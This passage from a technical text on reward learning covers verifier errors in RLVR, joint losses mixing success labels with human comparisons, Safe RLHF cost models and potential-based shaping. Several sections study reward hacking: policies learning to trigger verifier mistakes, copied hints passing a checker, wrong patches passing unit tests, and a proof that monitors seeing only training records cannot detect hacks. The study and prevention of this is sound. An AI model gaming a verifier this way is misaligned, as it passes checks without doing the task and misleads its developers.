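So far the label has always been right about the result. How often that holds depends largely on what produced it.

| Source of the label | Cost | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor or program | Work to set it up, then almost nothing per attempt | Misjudges every attempt of a certain kind |
| Human click | A person's time for every attempt | Misjudges results that are hidden or slow to check |
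| Model's judgement | Computing time for every attempt | Accepts wrong answers that look right |

Programs make different kinds of errors depending on what they check. Gupta and Joshi report that when rule-based checkers for mathematics accept an answer, it is right at least 99% of the time, but on average they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers. A checker may reject "0.5", for example, because the expected answer is written as "1/2". Unit tests more often accept wrong programs. An automated attacker found a repair that was known to be wrong but still passed on 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. A sensor can also register success wrongly. The weight sensor under the cupboard shelf would respond if a robot pressed on the shelf with its gripper.

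A person who can see into the cupboard will rarely misjudge whether the cup is in place, and can label the result with a click in seconds. People also notice results that a program wasn't written to check for, such as a cup lying on its side. But their labels are much less reliable when the result is hard to judge, as with the answers and programs that evaluators checked for Wen and colleagues.

Language models that judge answers cost little to run and can grade work that no simple program can check. Gupta and Joshi report that, on one set of mathematics problems, a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Some judges also accept meaningless text. Llama-3-70B, an older open model, accepted single symbols and stock openings 80.6% of the time on average. Judges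 also tend to make the same mistakes, so nine leading models together were worth only about two independent votes.

Developers can combine a rule-based checker with a small language model that rechecks only the answers the checker rejects. In one system, this raised the trained model's accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower.

### How training amplifies wrong labels

Random mistakes do surprisingly little harm. What the policy can learn depends on the difference between the average reward for correct answers and for wrong ones:

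J = (1 − share of correct answers rejected) − share of wrong answers accepted

If the verifier's verdicts are reversed 40% of the time, J is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a model improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. But another model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, so J doesn't reliably predict how much error a given model can tolerate.

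Verifier mistakes are far more dangerous when the policy can learn to trigger them. When researchers made a verifier accept any answer containing the word "python", the policy answered only 0.6% of problems correctly on an arithmetic task, compared with 85.6% with an accurate verifier.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse how such mistakes spread. They divide answers into correct ones, wrong ones that the verifier accepts (hacks) and rejected ones, and assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts an answer and q the share of accepted answers that are hacks. The probability of a correct answer is then p(1 − q), and it changes at the rate

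(1 − q) × (growth of p) − p × (growth of q)

Training on the verifier's reward raises p. Reward rises while correctness falls exactly when the second term is larger than the first, according to the paper's first proposition.

Whether q grows depends on how the policy's parameters connect the three kinds of answer. In the simplest case, there is one question with one answer of each kind, and each answer has its own adjustable score. If p_H is the probability of the hack and p_G that of the correct answer, the logarithm of p_H/p_G changes at the rate

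(1 − p) × (p_H − p_G)

The more common of two accepted answers becomes even more common relative to the other, although both earn the same reward. In a neural network, the answers share parameters, and two effects decide the result. First, hacks contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted answers, which always favours more hacks. Second, moving away from rejected answers and towards correct ones may make hacks more or less likely relative to correct answers. If the second effect makes hacks less likely by enough to outweigh the first, q shrinks.

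In small simulations, correctness rose throughout when hacks initially made up 10% of accepted answers. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 50%, it fell throughout.

The researchers also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a given rule. The verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt included a hint with the right last pair and at least one mistake before it, so copying the hint always passed. Before reinforcement learning, the model had been trained on examples of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. After twenty rounds of GRPO, the share of answers to test prompts that the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

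Nothing in the training record would have revealed this. Moya and colleagues prove that a record of prompts, answers, verdicts and updates has the same probability distribution whether every accepted answer is correct or some are hacks, because training never uses true correctness. Therefore, no monitor using only this record can reliably detect whether there are hacks or identify which answers they are, and no adjustment based on it can guarantee fewer hacks without risking fewer correct answers. The proofs apply only when the verifier is the sole source of information about correctness, so someone who knows more about the task can do better.

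Their remedy is to audit some accepted answers, which means finding out whether they are really correct. From the audits, the software estimates which change in the parameters would make hacks more common, then moves the policy the opposite way. It first removes the part of this correction that would alter the overall acceptance rate. With acceptance growing as before, every hack that disappears has to make room for a correct answer. The main theorem shows that a strong enough correction makes hacks less probable and correct answers more probable at that moment, provided the audits cover all the hacks the policy produces. If the correction also stays effective over time, then

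q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) × q(0) + D/(4λκ) × (1 − e^(−λκt))

where λ is the strength of the correction, κ measures how effective it is and D is an upper limit on the pressure towards hacks. The initial hacks fade away, and what remains is at most D/(4λκ), so a stronger correction leaves fewer.

| Training of the digit-replacement model | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 39.1% |
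| GRPO | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With correction, all accepted answers audited | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With correction, one in four audited | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Auditing one answer in four took about 72 audits per run. Keeping the acceptance rate steady made learning faster but didn't improve the final result. Without that step, the same correction ended at 98.4% with full auditing and 96.1% with a quarter of answers audited. The study didn't test the obvious alternative of using the audited labels directly as the reward. The setting also made the problem more likely to appear and easier to correct, because the researchers planted the shortcut, taught the model to use it and could audit answers without error. Audits of long programs or medical advice would cost far more and would contain mistakes.

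### What comparisons add to a success label

Human comparisons can supply much of what the outcome label omits. If a person prefers a smooth success to a jerky one, that preference ranks two attempts that have the same label. Comparisons between failures are also useful, especially early in training, when nearly every label is 0 but some attempts grasp the cup and others miss it.

People also notice side effects. If the robot breaks a glass on the way to the cupboard, the weight sensor still records a success. An engineer could add a sensor for broken glass, but only after thinking of the possibility. Someone watching the video will object without being told to look for it.

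A comparison can also reveal that a success wasn't genuine. Someone who sees one robot put the cup away and another press on the shelf will choose the first, although both have the label 1. A comparison can therefore catch some of the faults an audit would, but it is weaker evidence. If both robots press on the shelf, the judge still has to prefer one unless they can reject both. The judge must also be able to spot the fault. In the digit task, a copied hint looks like any other row of twelve digits to a person in a hurry.

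This suggests having people compare attempts with the same outcome label. A program can use the labels to rank a success above a failure, but not to rank two successes or two failures. Comparing attempts with the same label also lets judges spot hacks that the verifier accepted and correct answers that it rejected. However, if nobody compares a success with a failure, the data won't show how much smoothness people would give up for a better chance of success. Whoever combines the preferences with the outcome labels then has to choose that trade-off.

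## Adding success labels to the reward model's training

Outcome labels can be added to a reward model's training in four ways: as extra comparisons, as an extra term in the loss, as the target of a second output, or as data for a first round of training before any human comparisons exist. None of these requires new human judgments. But the labels can also change what the model has learned about how a task should be done, and some of these methods accidentally lower the reward for doing it smoothly.

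### Pairs of a success and a failure

The simplest method leaves the preference loss unchanged. Software pairs every success with every failure and records the success as preferred. For example, six successes and eight failures give 48 pairs, which can be used in training alongside the human comparisons.

Those 48 pairs hold far less information than 48 human judgements, because they all follow from 14 labels. One wrong label also affects many pairs, whereas a person's mistake affects only one comparison. If the sensor misses one of the six successes, that attempt counts as a failure, so the data gain five wrong pairs and lose eight right ones. The labels also don't rank the attempts in the other 43 possible pairs, which contain two successes or two failures.

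However, these pairs often compare complete attempts of different lengths, so they help to rule out a constant added to the reward at every step.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, trained reward models on pairs of this kind from real robots. Their method, PreferenceEKF, keeps a probability distribution over the reward model's parameters and uses it to choose the next pair to learn from. A distribution over every parameter of a neural network would be unwieldy, so the method varies only 200 numbers, z:

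θ = A z + θ*

Here θ stands for all the parameters, θ* is a fixed starting point and A is a fixed matrix. An extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a quantity from noisy measurements, treats each comparison as a measurement and updates the distribution over z. To choose the next pair, the software draws 100 reward models from the distribution and looks for a pair on which the models make confident but conflicting predictions.

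In most of the experiments, a program generated the comparisons from the true reward of a simulated task. For the robot test, Zhou and Biyik used SOAR, a collection of attempts by five robot arms at jobs such as putting a blue block in a wooden bowl. They paired successes with failures at the same job and found only three jobs with enough of both. PreferenceEKF and one other method predicted unseen pairs best out of five. (On the simulated tasks, the other method took 780 minutes and PreferenceEKF took 12.)

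This is weak evidence for success pairs. The reward model received the gripper's position and rotation and whether it was open, but nothing about the block, so it had to recognise success from the arm's movements. The researchers didn't train a robot with the resulting reward model. In their simulated tasks, the five methods differed clearly in how well they predicted comparisons, yet the policies trained on their rewards performed about equally well. When the comparisons came from crowdworkers, none of the methods predicted them well. Choosing pairs carefully also saves less work here than with human judges, because the outcome of every attempt is already recorded.

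Qiu, Cui and colleagues (2026) also contrast successes with failures in *Preference-Based Policy Optimization from Sparse-Reward Offline Dataset*, but they train the policy directly instead of fitting a reward model. They build on contrastive preference learning, which *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) presents as a way to learn from human feedback without reinforcement learning.

Qiu and colleagues use fixed recordings with sparse rewards. A value function (an estimate of the future return from each situation) can be far too optimistic about situations that such recordings hardly cover, so they avoid estimating one. They also contrast the successes with artificial behaviours from outside the recordings. They report substantially better results than earlier methods on sparse-reward benchmarks. Artificial behaviours might have helped the feeding robot of Tien and colleagues, whose recordings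 contained no attempt with the spoon behind the head. But contrasting successes with them could also penalise a good technique that nobody recorded.

### A threshold for success

A second method keeps the labels as labels. It assumes that the chance of success depends on how far an attempt's return lies above a threshold b:

P(success) = σ(R(X) − b)

Let y be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and write p for the predicted chance of success. The outcome term is the cross-entropy over all labelled attempts, and the joint loss adds it to the preference loss with a weight λ:

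outcome term = −Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

joint loss = preference loss + λ × outcome term

Training adjusts b along with the reward model. The derivative of the outcome term with respect to b is the sum of y − p over the labelled attempts. This sum is zero at the best b, so the predicted chances of success add up to the number of recorded successes.

Adding 10 to both b and every return leaves all the predictions unchanged. The labels therefore determine only R − b, so the developer may as well set b to 0. A return of 0 then means that success and failure are equally likely, a meaning that comparisons alone cannot give it.

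A constant c added to every step, however, shifts long attempts more than short ones, so no single b can offset it. In the earlier example, a 10-step success has a return of 3 and a 50-step failure has a return of 0. The best b is 1.5, which gives an outcome term of 0.40. With c = 0.1, the returns become 4 and 5, the best b becomes 4.5, and the outcome term rises to 1.95.

However, training on the labels favours the constant that best predicts success, which may not be the right one. With c = −0.1, the two returns become 2 and −5, and the outcome term drops to 0.06. If most successes in the data are quick and most failures slow, training will push the constant below zero, and a policy may then get a higher return by giving up early. Slow successes and quick failures counteract this.

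### Safe RLHF's cost model

The closest precedent for the joint loss comes from language models. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. Crowdworkers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violation. They then ranked answers to the same prompt by harmlessness and, separately, by helpfulness.

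If X is the more harmful answer of a pair, the pair's loss is

−log σ(C(X) − C(Y)) − log σ(s_X × C(X)) − log σ(s_Y × C(Y))

where C is the cost and s is +1 for an answer marked harmful and −1 for one marked safe. This is the joint loss with b = 0 and λ = 1, except that a label counts again in every pair that contains its answer.

Dai and colleagues justify the last two terms by imagining an answer on the border between safe and harmful, with a cost of 0. Marking an answer harmful or safe amounts to judging it worse or better than the borderline one, so each label becomes an ordinary Bradley–Terry comparison. In the cup example, a success label would likewise be a comparison with an imaginary attempt whose return is b.

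In the second and third of three training rounds, the researchers also added a small penalty on the square of every score, which pulls the average score towards 0. The helpfulness reward has no labels, so this penalty sets its zero point, and a score of 0 means only that an answer is average.

| Accuracy on unseen data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, ranking by helpfulness | 78.1% | 75.7% | 77.3% |
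| Cost model, ranking by harmlessness | 74.5% | 76.1% | 74.2% |
| Cost model, safe or harmful | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% |

Accuracy of around 75% on the rankings is respectable, because the crowdworkers themselves agreed on safety only 66.5% of the time.

Policy training then used the helpfulness reward together with a limit on the cost. Over the three rounds, the share of harmful answers to the evaluation prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. Much besides the loss contributed to this drop, including prompts that researchers wrote to provoke harmful answers. In a narrower test, a safety classifier's output replaced the cost model, and training reduced harm much less efficiently. The comparisons apparently supplied information that the labels lacked, probably about degrees of harm. Dai and colleagues didn't run the matching test, with a cost model trained without labels. As they point out, their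 method needs the labels to determine where the limit lies.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, propose a rival method and want to drop the comparisons from the cost model. A prompt with k answers has k labels but k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so they argue that the comparisons swamp the labels. In their example, a very safe answer has a cost of −0.9, and a second answer is also safe but slightly more harmful. N comparisons push the second answer's cost C up, K labels push it down, and the two forces balance where

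K × σ(C) = N × σ(−0.9 − C)

With five answers, K is 5, N is 10, and C is about 0.1. The model would then treat a safe answer as harmful.

The example is weaker than it looks. It counts all ten pairs as comparisons between the same two answers. It also holds the first answer's cost at −0.9, although the comparisons and the labels would both push it lower. Most importantly, Dai and colleagues' loss has two label terms for every comparison, so the number of label terms grows as fast as the number of pairs. Replacing K with N on the left-hand side gives C = −0.45, well on the safe side. The warning does apply to a developer who counts each label once and each pair once.

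In an experiment, Pandit and colleagues trained a classifier on 2,500 labelled answers and no comparisons, then tested it on 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF language model. The classifier classified 786 as safe, and human experts confirmed that 714 of those were safe. The cost model of Dai and colleagues classified only 94 as safe, and the experts confirmed 86 of them, so it rejected at least 628 safe answers. It often gave a high cost to harmless answers that contained words such as "unethical".

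That is a serious failure for a model that is supposed to put zero in the right place. But the two cost models also differed in their training data and in the language model they started from, so the test doesn't show that combining comparisons with labels caused the failure. The classifier test by Dai and colleagues is evidence against that explanation, but neither group tested a change in the loss alone.

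### When labels count against smoothness

The cup example shows a subtler problem with the joint loss. Suppose people choose the smooth attempt over the jerky one 88% of the time when both succeed or both fail, and also choose the jerky success B over the smooth failure C 88% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then gives w_m = 2 and w_s = 4.

Now calculate the outcome term over the four attempts, with w_s = 4 and the best b.

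| | Return with w_m = 0 (b = 2) | Return with w_m = 2 (b = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| A: smooth, succeeds | 4 | 6 |
| B: jerky, succeeds | 4 | 4 |
| C: smooth, fails | 0 | 2 |
| D: jerky, fails | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome term | 0.51 | 0.72 |

The outcome term is lower when smoothness has no weight, even though the labels contain no information about how much people value smoothness. With w_m = 2, the model predicts a 95% chance of success for A and 73% for B. Both succeeded, so B's prediction adds a good deal to the loss, and C's does too for the same reason. A single score has to express what people like and predict the sensor's reading. Smoothness affects what people like but doesn't help predict the reading, so the two losses push its weight in opposite directions.

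How far w_m falls depends on λ. The next table keeps w_s at 4 and uses two human comparisons, A against B and C against D. In each, people prefer the smooth attempt 88% of the time.

| λ | Best w_m | Predicted preference for the smooth attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 87% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 62% |

Raising w_s shrinks the outcome term, to 0.11 with w_s = 8 and w_m = 2, but the model then predicts that people will prefer B to C 99.8% of the time instead of 88%. A robot trained on that reward would accept far more jerkiness or breakage for a small gain in reliability.

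Training on pairs of a success and a failure has the same side effect, but to a lesser degree. With w_s = 4, the total loss on the four possible pairs rises from 0.07 at w_m = 0 to 0.17 at w_m = 2, because B's reward then exceeds C's by less.

The effect is worst when the comparisons don't isolate the effect of smoothness. In the file that contains only comparisons between A and D, the data require w_m + w_s to be about 3, and the labels were supposed to determine how that sum is divided between the two weights. The outcome term is 1.35 with w_m = 1 and w_s = 2, 0.81 with weights of 0 and 3, and 0.56 with weights of −1 and 4. It keeps falling as w_m decreases, so only a penalty on large parameters stops training from lowering w_m further. The joint loss would therefore train a robot to move jerkily. A few human comparisons between attempts with the same outcome would prevent this, which is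 another reason to collect them.

### A second output or a margin

One way to avoid the conflict is to have the network produce two numbers. Its lower layers turn the trajectory into a set of features, which two small final layers take as input. One computes the return and learns from comparisons, while the other computes the chance of success and learns from outcome labels. In the cup example, the return can keep its weights of 2 and 4, while the success output uses weights of 0 for smoothness and 10 for success, with a threshold of 5. The preference loss is then at its minimum, and the outcome term is 0.03.

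The labels still affect the return, but only by shaping the shared features. To predict success, the network must learn a feature of the video that indicates it, and the return can then use the same feature. This could matter a great deal, since the itch-scratching robot of Tien and colleagues improved sharply when its reward model received a direct indication that a scratch had occurred. Robometer, the general robot reward model, similarly combines losses for comparisons, progress and success.

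But the return may not use that feature. If the only comparisons are between A and D, the success output may be perfect while the return still depends only on smoothness. The return doesn't gain a meaningful zero point either. The developer then has to use the success output later, for instance as a separate reward during policy training.

A margin keeps the single score but limits what the labels can demand. For a required distance m from the threshold, the loss is

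max(0, m − (R − b)) for a success, and max(0, m + (R − b)) for a failure

An attempt adds nothing to the loss once it is on the correct side by at least m. With m = 1 and w_s = 4, the outcome loss is zero for every w_m from −2 to 2, so within that range only the comparisons affect how much the model rewards smoothness. The cross-entropy version never reaches zero, so it keeps changing the weights.

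The margin also makes the developer's choice explicit. In the cup example, success must be worth at least 2m more than smoothness. If people prefer some careful failures to reckless successes, perhaps because the reckless robot breaks glasses, the margin will override those preferences whenever λ is large.

### Starting from known failures

A fourth method uses only bad attempts and uses them before anyone compares anything. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, call it Sub-optimal Data Pre-training. It has three stages:

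1. A policy that acts at random produces 50,000 steps of poor behaviour. Software labels each step with the lowest reward the task allows, such as 0, and trains the reward model to predict that number by minimising the squared error.
2. The same steps go into the policy's memory. The policy practises for a while and produces new behaviour, so people don't spend their first comparisons on random flailing.
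3. Ordinary preference-based reinforcement learning begins, starting from the pre-trained reward model.

The researchers added the first two stages to four existing algorithms and tested each on nine simulated walking, balancing and manipulation tasks. A program made the comparisons from the true reward. Pre-training significantly improved the final result or the speed of learning in 23 of the 36 combinations and significantly harmed none. In a separate test that used numerical ratings instead of comparisons, dropping either stage made the results worse. In that test, 5,000 bad steps were too few, but 15,000 worked about as well as 50,000.

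Muslimani and Taylor also recruited 16 people, who made 40 comparisons for a simulated pendulum and 48 for balancing a pole on a cart. Fewer than half of the 45 preference-learning studies they surveyed had tested their method on anyone but the authors. On both tasks, pre-training significantly improved final performance or learning speed over PEBBLE, one of the four algorithms. But both tasks are easy, and Muslimani and Taylor chose them because a few dozen comparisons are enough.

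Random behaviour works well here because almost every step of it is worthless. Muslimani and Taylor's condition is that the true reward at each step should be close to the minimum. Failures on a long task often don't meet this condition. If the smooth failure C enters the pre-training data with a target of 0, w_m has to be 0, and the later comparisons must raise it again. An attempt that grasps the cup, carries it across the room and drops it just short of the shelf would teach the reward model that grasping and carrying are worth nothing. That label is correct under a strictly sparse reward, but it is a poor start for a model meant to guide the policy through the steps before success.

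Bad data can still be usable when the behaviour is somewhat better than random. In three tests, the data came from a half-trained policy for a related task with the same simulated robot, such as standing instead of walking. These policies scored 15% to 20% of what a fully trained one would, and pre-training on their data worked about as well as pre-training on random behaviour from the target task.

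Pre-training also sets the reward's zero point, because the network learns to match a number at each step. Later training on comparisons between clips of equal length neither corrects that zero point nor holds it in place, so it may drift as the network's parameters change. Continuing to train on some of the bad data would presumably prevent this drift.

### Weighing labels against comparisons

The weight λ looks like an arbitrary setting, but probability theory gives it a natural value. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe many kinds of human behaviour as choices that reveal a reward function, often without the person intending it. Their examples run from demonstrations and comparisons to pushing a robot away or switching it off. Once each kind of feedback has a formula for how probable it is under a given reward function, Bayes' rule can combine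 them:

P(R | comparisons, labels) ∝ P(R) × P(comparisons | R) × P(labels | R)

P(R) expresses which reward functions seemed plausible before seeing the data. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum of three terms, each with a weight of 1. P(R) becomes a penalty on implausible reward functions, such as those with large parameters; P(comparisons | R) becomes the preference loss; and P(labels | R) becomes the outcome term.

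So λ = 1 is correct if the formulas are right and the observations are independent given the reward function, but both conditions often fail.

A person who clicks "success" fits the account of Jeon and colleagues quite well, since the click can count as a choice between the attempt and a borderline one. A weight sensor doesn't choose anything, so for its labels σ(R − b) is only a guess about how success relates to return. In the cup example it is a bad guess, because it implies that smooth attempts succeed more often than jerky ones. This formula also treats the sensor as equally noisy as a human judge, since a point of return changes both probabilities in the same way.

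The outcome term can have its own steepness α, as in σ(α(R − b)), to allow for a more reliable source of labels. With α = 4 and the weights from the earlier table, the term is almost 0 at w_m = 0 and only 0.04 at w_m = 2, so most of the pull against smoothness disappears.

Pairs of a success and a failure are not independent, because they share labels. Treating 48 pairs built from 14 labels as 48 separate observations makes the model much more confident than the labels justify. A rough correction is to multiply each pair's loss by 14/48, or about 0.29. Using the same labels both in pairs and in the outcome term counts them twice.

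The effect of λ also depends on whether the software sums or averages the losses. Suppose there are 1,000 human comparisons and 14 labels. If each loss is an average over its own data, λ = 1 gives the two sets equal weight, so one label counts about 71 times as much as one comparison. If each loss is a sum, λ = 1 gives one label the same weight as one comparison. A value of λ from another experiment therefore means little without the definition of the loss.

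Many developers would choose λ by testing several values on held-out data, but they would still have to decide which kind of error is worse, because accuracy on held-out labels will tend to be highest with a large λ and accuracy on held-out comparisons with a small one. Accuracy on held-out data is also a poor predictor of how the policy will perform, as Tien and colleagues found. A better test is to train a policy with each value of λ, count each policy's successes and ask people to compare how the policies behave. Few people do this, probably because it is expensive.

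The outcome term can also be low simply because most attempts fail. If 5 of 100 attempts succeed, a reward model can give every attempt the same return, place b 2.9 points above it and predict a 5% chance of success each time. The outcome term is then 0.20 per attempt, although the model cannot tell successes from failures. If half the attempts had succeeded, a model that gave them all the same return would have a loss of 0.69 even with the best choice of b.

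Counting each success 19 times restores the balance but moves the threshold, because b falls by log 19, or about 2.9. An attempt exactly at the new threshold actually has a 5% chance of success, not 50%. This is harmless if the reward is only used to rank attempts, but it matters if the robot uses the threshold to decide whether it has finished.

Each pair has one success and one failure, so the pairs are always balanced. Five successes and 95 failures give 475 pairs, but every success appears in 95 of them. If all five successes happened on a sunny afternoon, the reward model may learn to reward sunlight, and adding more failures recorded without sunlight would strengthen the mistake. Correcting it requires successes under other conditions or failures in sunlight.

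## Keeping preference and success as separate rewards

Outcome labels in the joint loss can reduce the weight on smoothness. Developers can avoid this by training the reward model on comparisons alone and adding the outcome label when they train the policy. They then have to decide how much weight to give the reward model's score relative to success.

### A weighted sum on short and long tasks

The simplest combination gives each attempt a total reward of

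success + λ × (sum of the preference reward over all steps)

where λ now stands for the weight on the preference reward. Suppose the reward model has learned only about smoothness and gives 1 to every smooth step and 0 to every jerky one. Over H steps, the smooth success A earns 1 + λH, the jerky success B earns 1, the smooth failure C earns λH and the jerky failure D earns 0.

So C, the smooth failure, earns more reward than B, the jerky success, when λ exceeds 1/H. On a task of 500 steps, λ has to stay below 0.002. A 200-second espresso attempt has 10,000 steps, so the limit is 0.0001. A weight of 0.001 would be safe on the first task, but on the second it would give a smooth failure ten times the reward of a jerky success.

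Discounting makes this worse, because the reward for success comes at the end, while the reward for smoothness starts at the first step. With a discount factor of 0.99, a success on step 500 is worth 0.0066 at the start, while 500 smooth steps are worth 99. The limit on λ falls from 0.002 to about 0.00007.

When attempts end on success, rewarding smoothness at every step can also encourage delay. A smooth success after T steps earns 1 + λT, so without discounting, any positive λ makes it better to hold the cup in front of the cupboard until just before time runs out. Giving smooth steps 0 and jerky steps −1 removes the reward for delay, but a jerky robot then earns more by stopping sooner. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't show which version is right, because the two differ only by a constant at every step.

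Dividing the preference sum by the length of the attempt removes the dependence on H, so λ only has to stay below 1. But the average is known only at the end, so the policy again gets a single number for the whole attempt.

All this assumes that the reward model did not learn to reward success. If it learned weights of 2 for smoothness and 4 for success over a whole attempt, C earns 2λ and B earns 1 + 4λ, so B scores higher at every λ. But the weighted sum then counts success twice. With λ = 0.5, success is worth three times as much as smoothness, although the people who made the comparisons valued it only twice as much.

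### How far a preference term can distort the task

Policies differ in how often they succeed, so the limit on λ is usually tighter than a comparison of B with C suggests. If a smooth policy succeeds 60% of the time and a jerky one always succeeds, the smooth one scores higher once λH exceeds 0.4. If the success rates were 99% and 100%, the threshold would be 0.01.

Wu, Kang and Yin (2026), in *IncentRL*, work out general limits for a related kind of reward. Their preference term is a penalty that depends on what an action leads to:

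reward − β × D(p ‖ q)

Here p gives the probabilities of the action's outcomes, q gives the probabilities the designer would prefer, and β is the weight. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when p and q match and grows as they differ more. The designer specifies q directly, without human comparisons, but the arithmetic applies to any bounded penalty.

The paper's first example has two actions. One earns no task reward but has exactly the preferred outcomes, so it has no penalty and is worth 0. The other earns a reward of 1 but always leads to an outcome that has probability 1/4 under q, which gives a penalty of log 4, or about 1.39. With the penalty weighted by β, the second action is worth 1 − 1.39β. The best choice therefore flips at β = 0.72, and the policy's task reward drops from 1 to 0 without a gradual decline that would warn a developer.

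In a second example, two actions both earn 1 but have penalties of 0.29 and 1.39. With any positive β, the first scores higher. A preference between the smooth success A and the jerky success B should work the same way.

In a third example, one action brings no immediate penalty but leads to a penalty of 1 on every later step, while the other brings a penalty of 1 now and none afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total penalty is 9 for the first action and 1 for the second. Just as a graceful reach can end in an awkward grip, a robot that only avoided the immediate penalty would choose the first action and incur the larger total.

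If no step's penalty exceeds C, the total penalty can't exceed C/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Wu and colleagues show that the best policy under the combined reward therefore loses at most βC/(1 − γ) of the original return. Suppose also that the best action in every situation beats the next best by at least Δ. The best actions are then certain to stay the same if

βC/(1 − γ) < Δ

The proof is that the penalty lowers the value of every action by between 0 and βC/(1 − γ), which isn't enough to close a gap of Δ. The factor 1/(1 − γ) corresponds to H. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99, as a longer task might require, makes the largest β for which the guarantee holds ten times smaller. Δ is likely to shrink as well, since one action among thousands seldom changes the chance of success by much.

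The guarantee covers the worst case, and results can be better in practice. On a small grid-world task where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, β = 0.01 gave 98% success after two million steps, against 90.5% without the penalty, averaged over three runs. The penalty depended only on the distance to the goal and reached almost 7 far from it. If γ was 0.99, a typical value, βC/(1 − γ) would have been about 6.9, far more than any gap in a task where success is worth 1. The experiment doesn't show that the divergence itself helped, because Wu and colleagues didn't compare it with a plain distance penalty. Their penalty also never fell below 2.76, even at the goal, so some of the gain may have come from a constant penalty that pushed the agent to finish sooner.

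### Added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

One kind of added reward needs no limit on its weight. Ng, Harada and Russell identified it in 1999, and Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, treats their theorem as the classical safety guarantee for added rewards. It is the discounted version of the potential shaping that comparisons between complete attempts leave undetermined. Let Φ give each situation a number, its potential, and add to every step from s to s′ the reward

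F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an attempt that passes through s₀, s₁ and so on up to s_T, the added rewards, discounted to the start, come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If Φ is zero wherever an attempt can end, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The policy doesn't choose where it starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and their order stays as it was. The argument also works from any later situation s, where shaping lowers the value of every available action by Φ(s) and so leaves the best action the best.

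*Robusta* (2021) restates the second half of the theorem, which says that for any added reward that is not a potential difference, there is a task in which no policy that is best with the reward is also best without it. To see why, suppose an added reward F has the same discounted total, G(s), along every route from a situation s to the end. Then G(s) = F + γG(s′) on every step, and setting Φ = −G gives F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is a potential difference. Any other F must therefore have different totals along two routes from the same situation. If the route with the lower total is better for the task, but by less than the difference between the totals, adding F reverses the choice. A bonus for every smooth step is a reward of this kind, so it needs a small λ.

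The next table applies shaping to the cup task without discounting. Φ is 0 at the start, 0.3 once the robot holds the cup and 0.6 once it reaches the cupboard.

| Event | Φ afterwards | Reward in a success | Reward if the robot drops the cup at the cupboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grips the cup | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Reaches the cupboard | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Attempt ends | 0 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | −0.6 |
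| Total | | 1 | 0 |

The totals equal the outcome labels, but the policy gets its first feedback when it grips the cup. The last step has to subtract whatever potential remains. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise requires the potential to be zero in every final situation. Otherwise, the robot that dropped the cup would keep 0.6 and might learn only to reach the cupboard.

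How much shaping helps depends on Φ. The ideal potential is V*, the highest return still obtainable, which also appeared in the formula for regret. On a task where actions have certain results, the shaped reward of a step is then exactly minus its regret. The best action scores 0 and the others score less, so the policy needs to look only one step ahead. Nobody knows V* before training, but an estimate of the chance of success from each situation comes close on a task with a sparse reward. (Other methods reward a policy for visiting the situations that successful attempts visited.)

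Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains why shaping has no permanent effect. Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the value of each action. Wiewiora proves that a learner whose initial estimates are based on Φ makes the same updates throughout as one that starts without them and receives the shaping rewards. The potential is, in effect, a first guess about which situations are promising, and experience eventually overrides it.

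This also means that shaping can't express a preference for smoothness. The successes A and B begin in the same state, so shaping changes both returns by −Φ(s₀), and with the same outcome label they remain tied. A potential that is higher during smooth motion adds reward when the robot starts to move smoothly and takes it away when the robot stops. Adding a record of past jerks to the state doesn't help, because Φ must be zero at the end regardless of the record. If people prefer A to B, the reward has to change which policies are best.

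### Fading the preferences out

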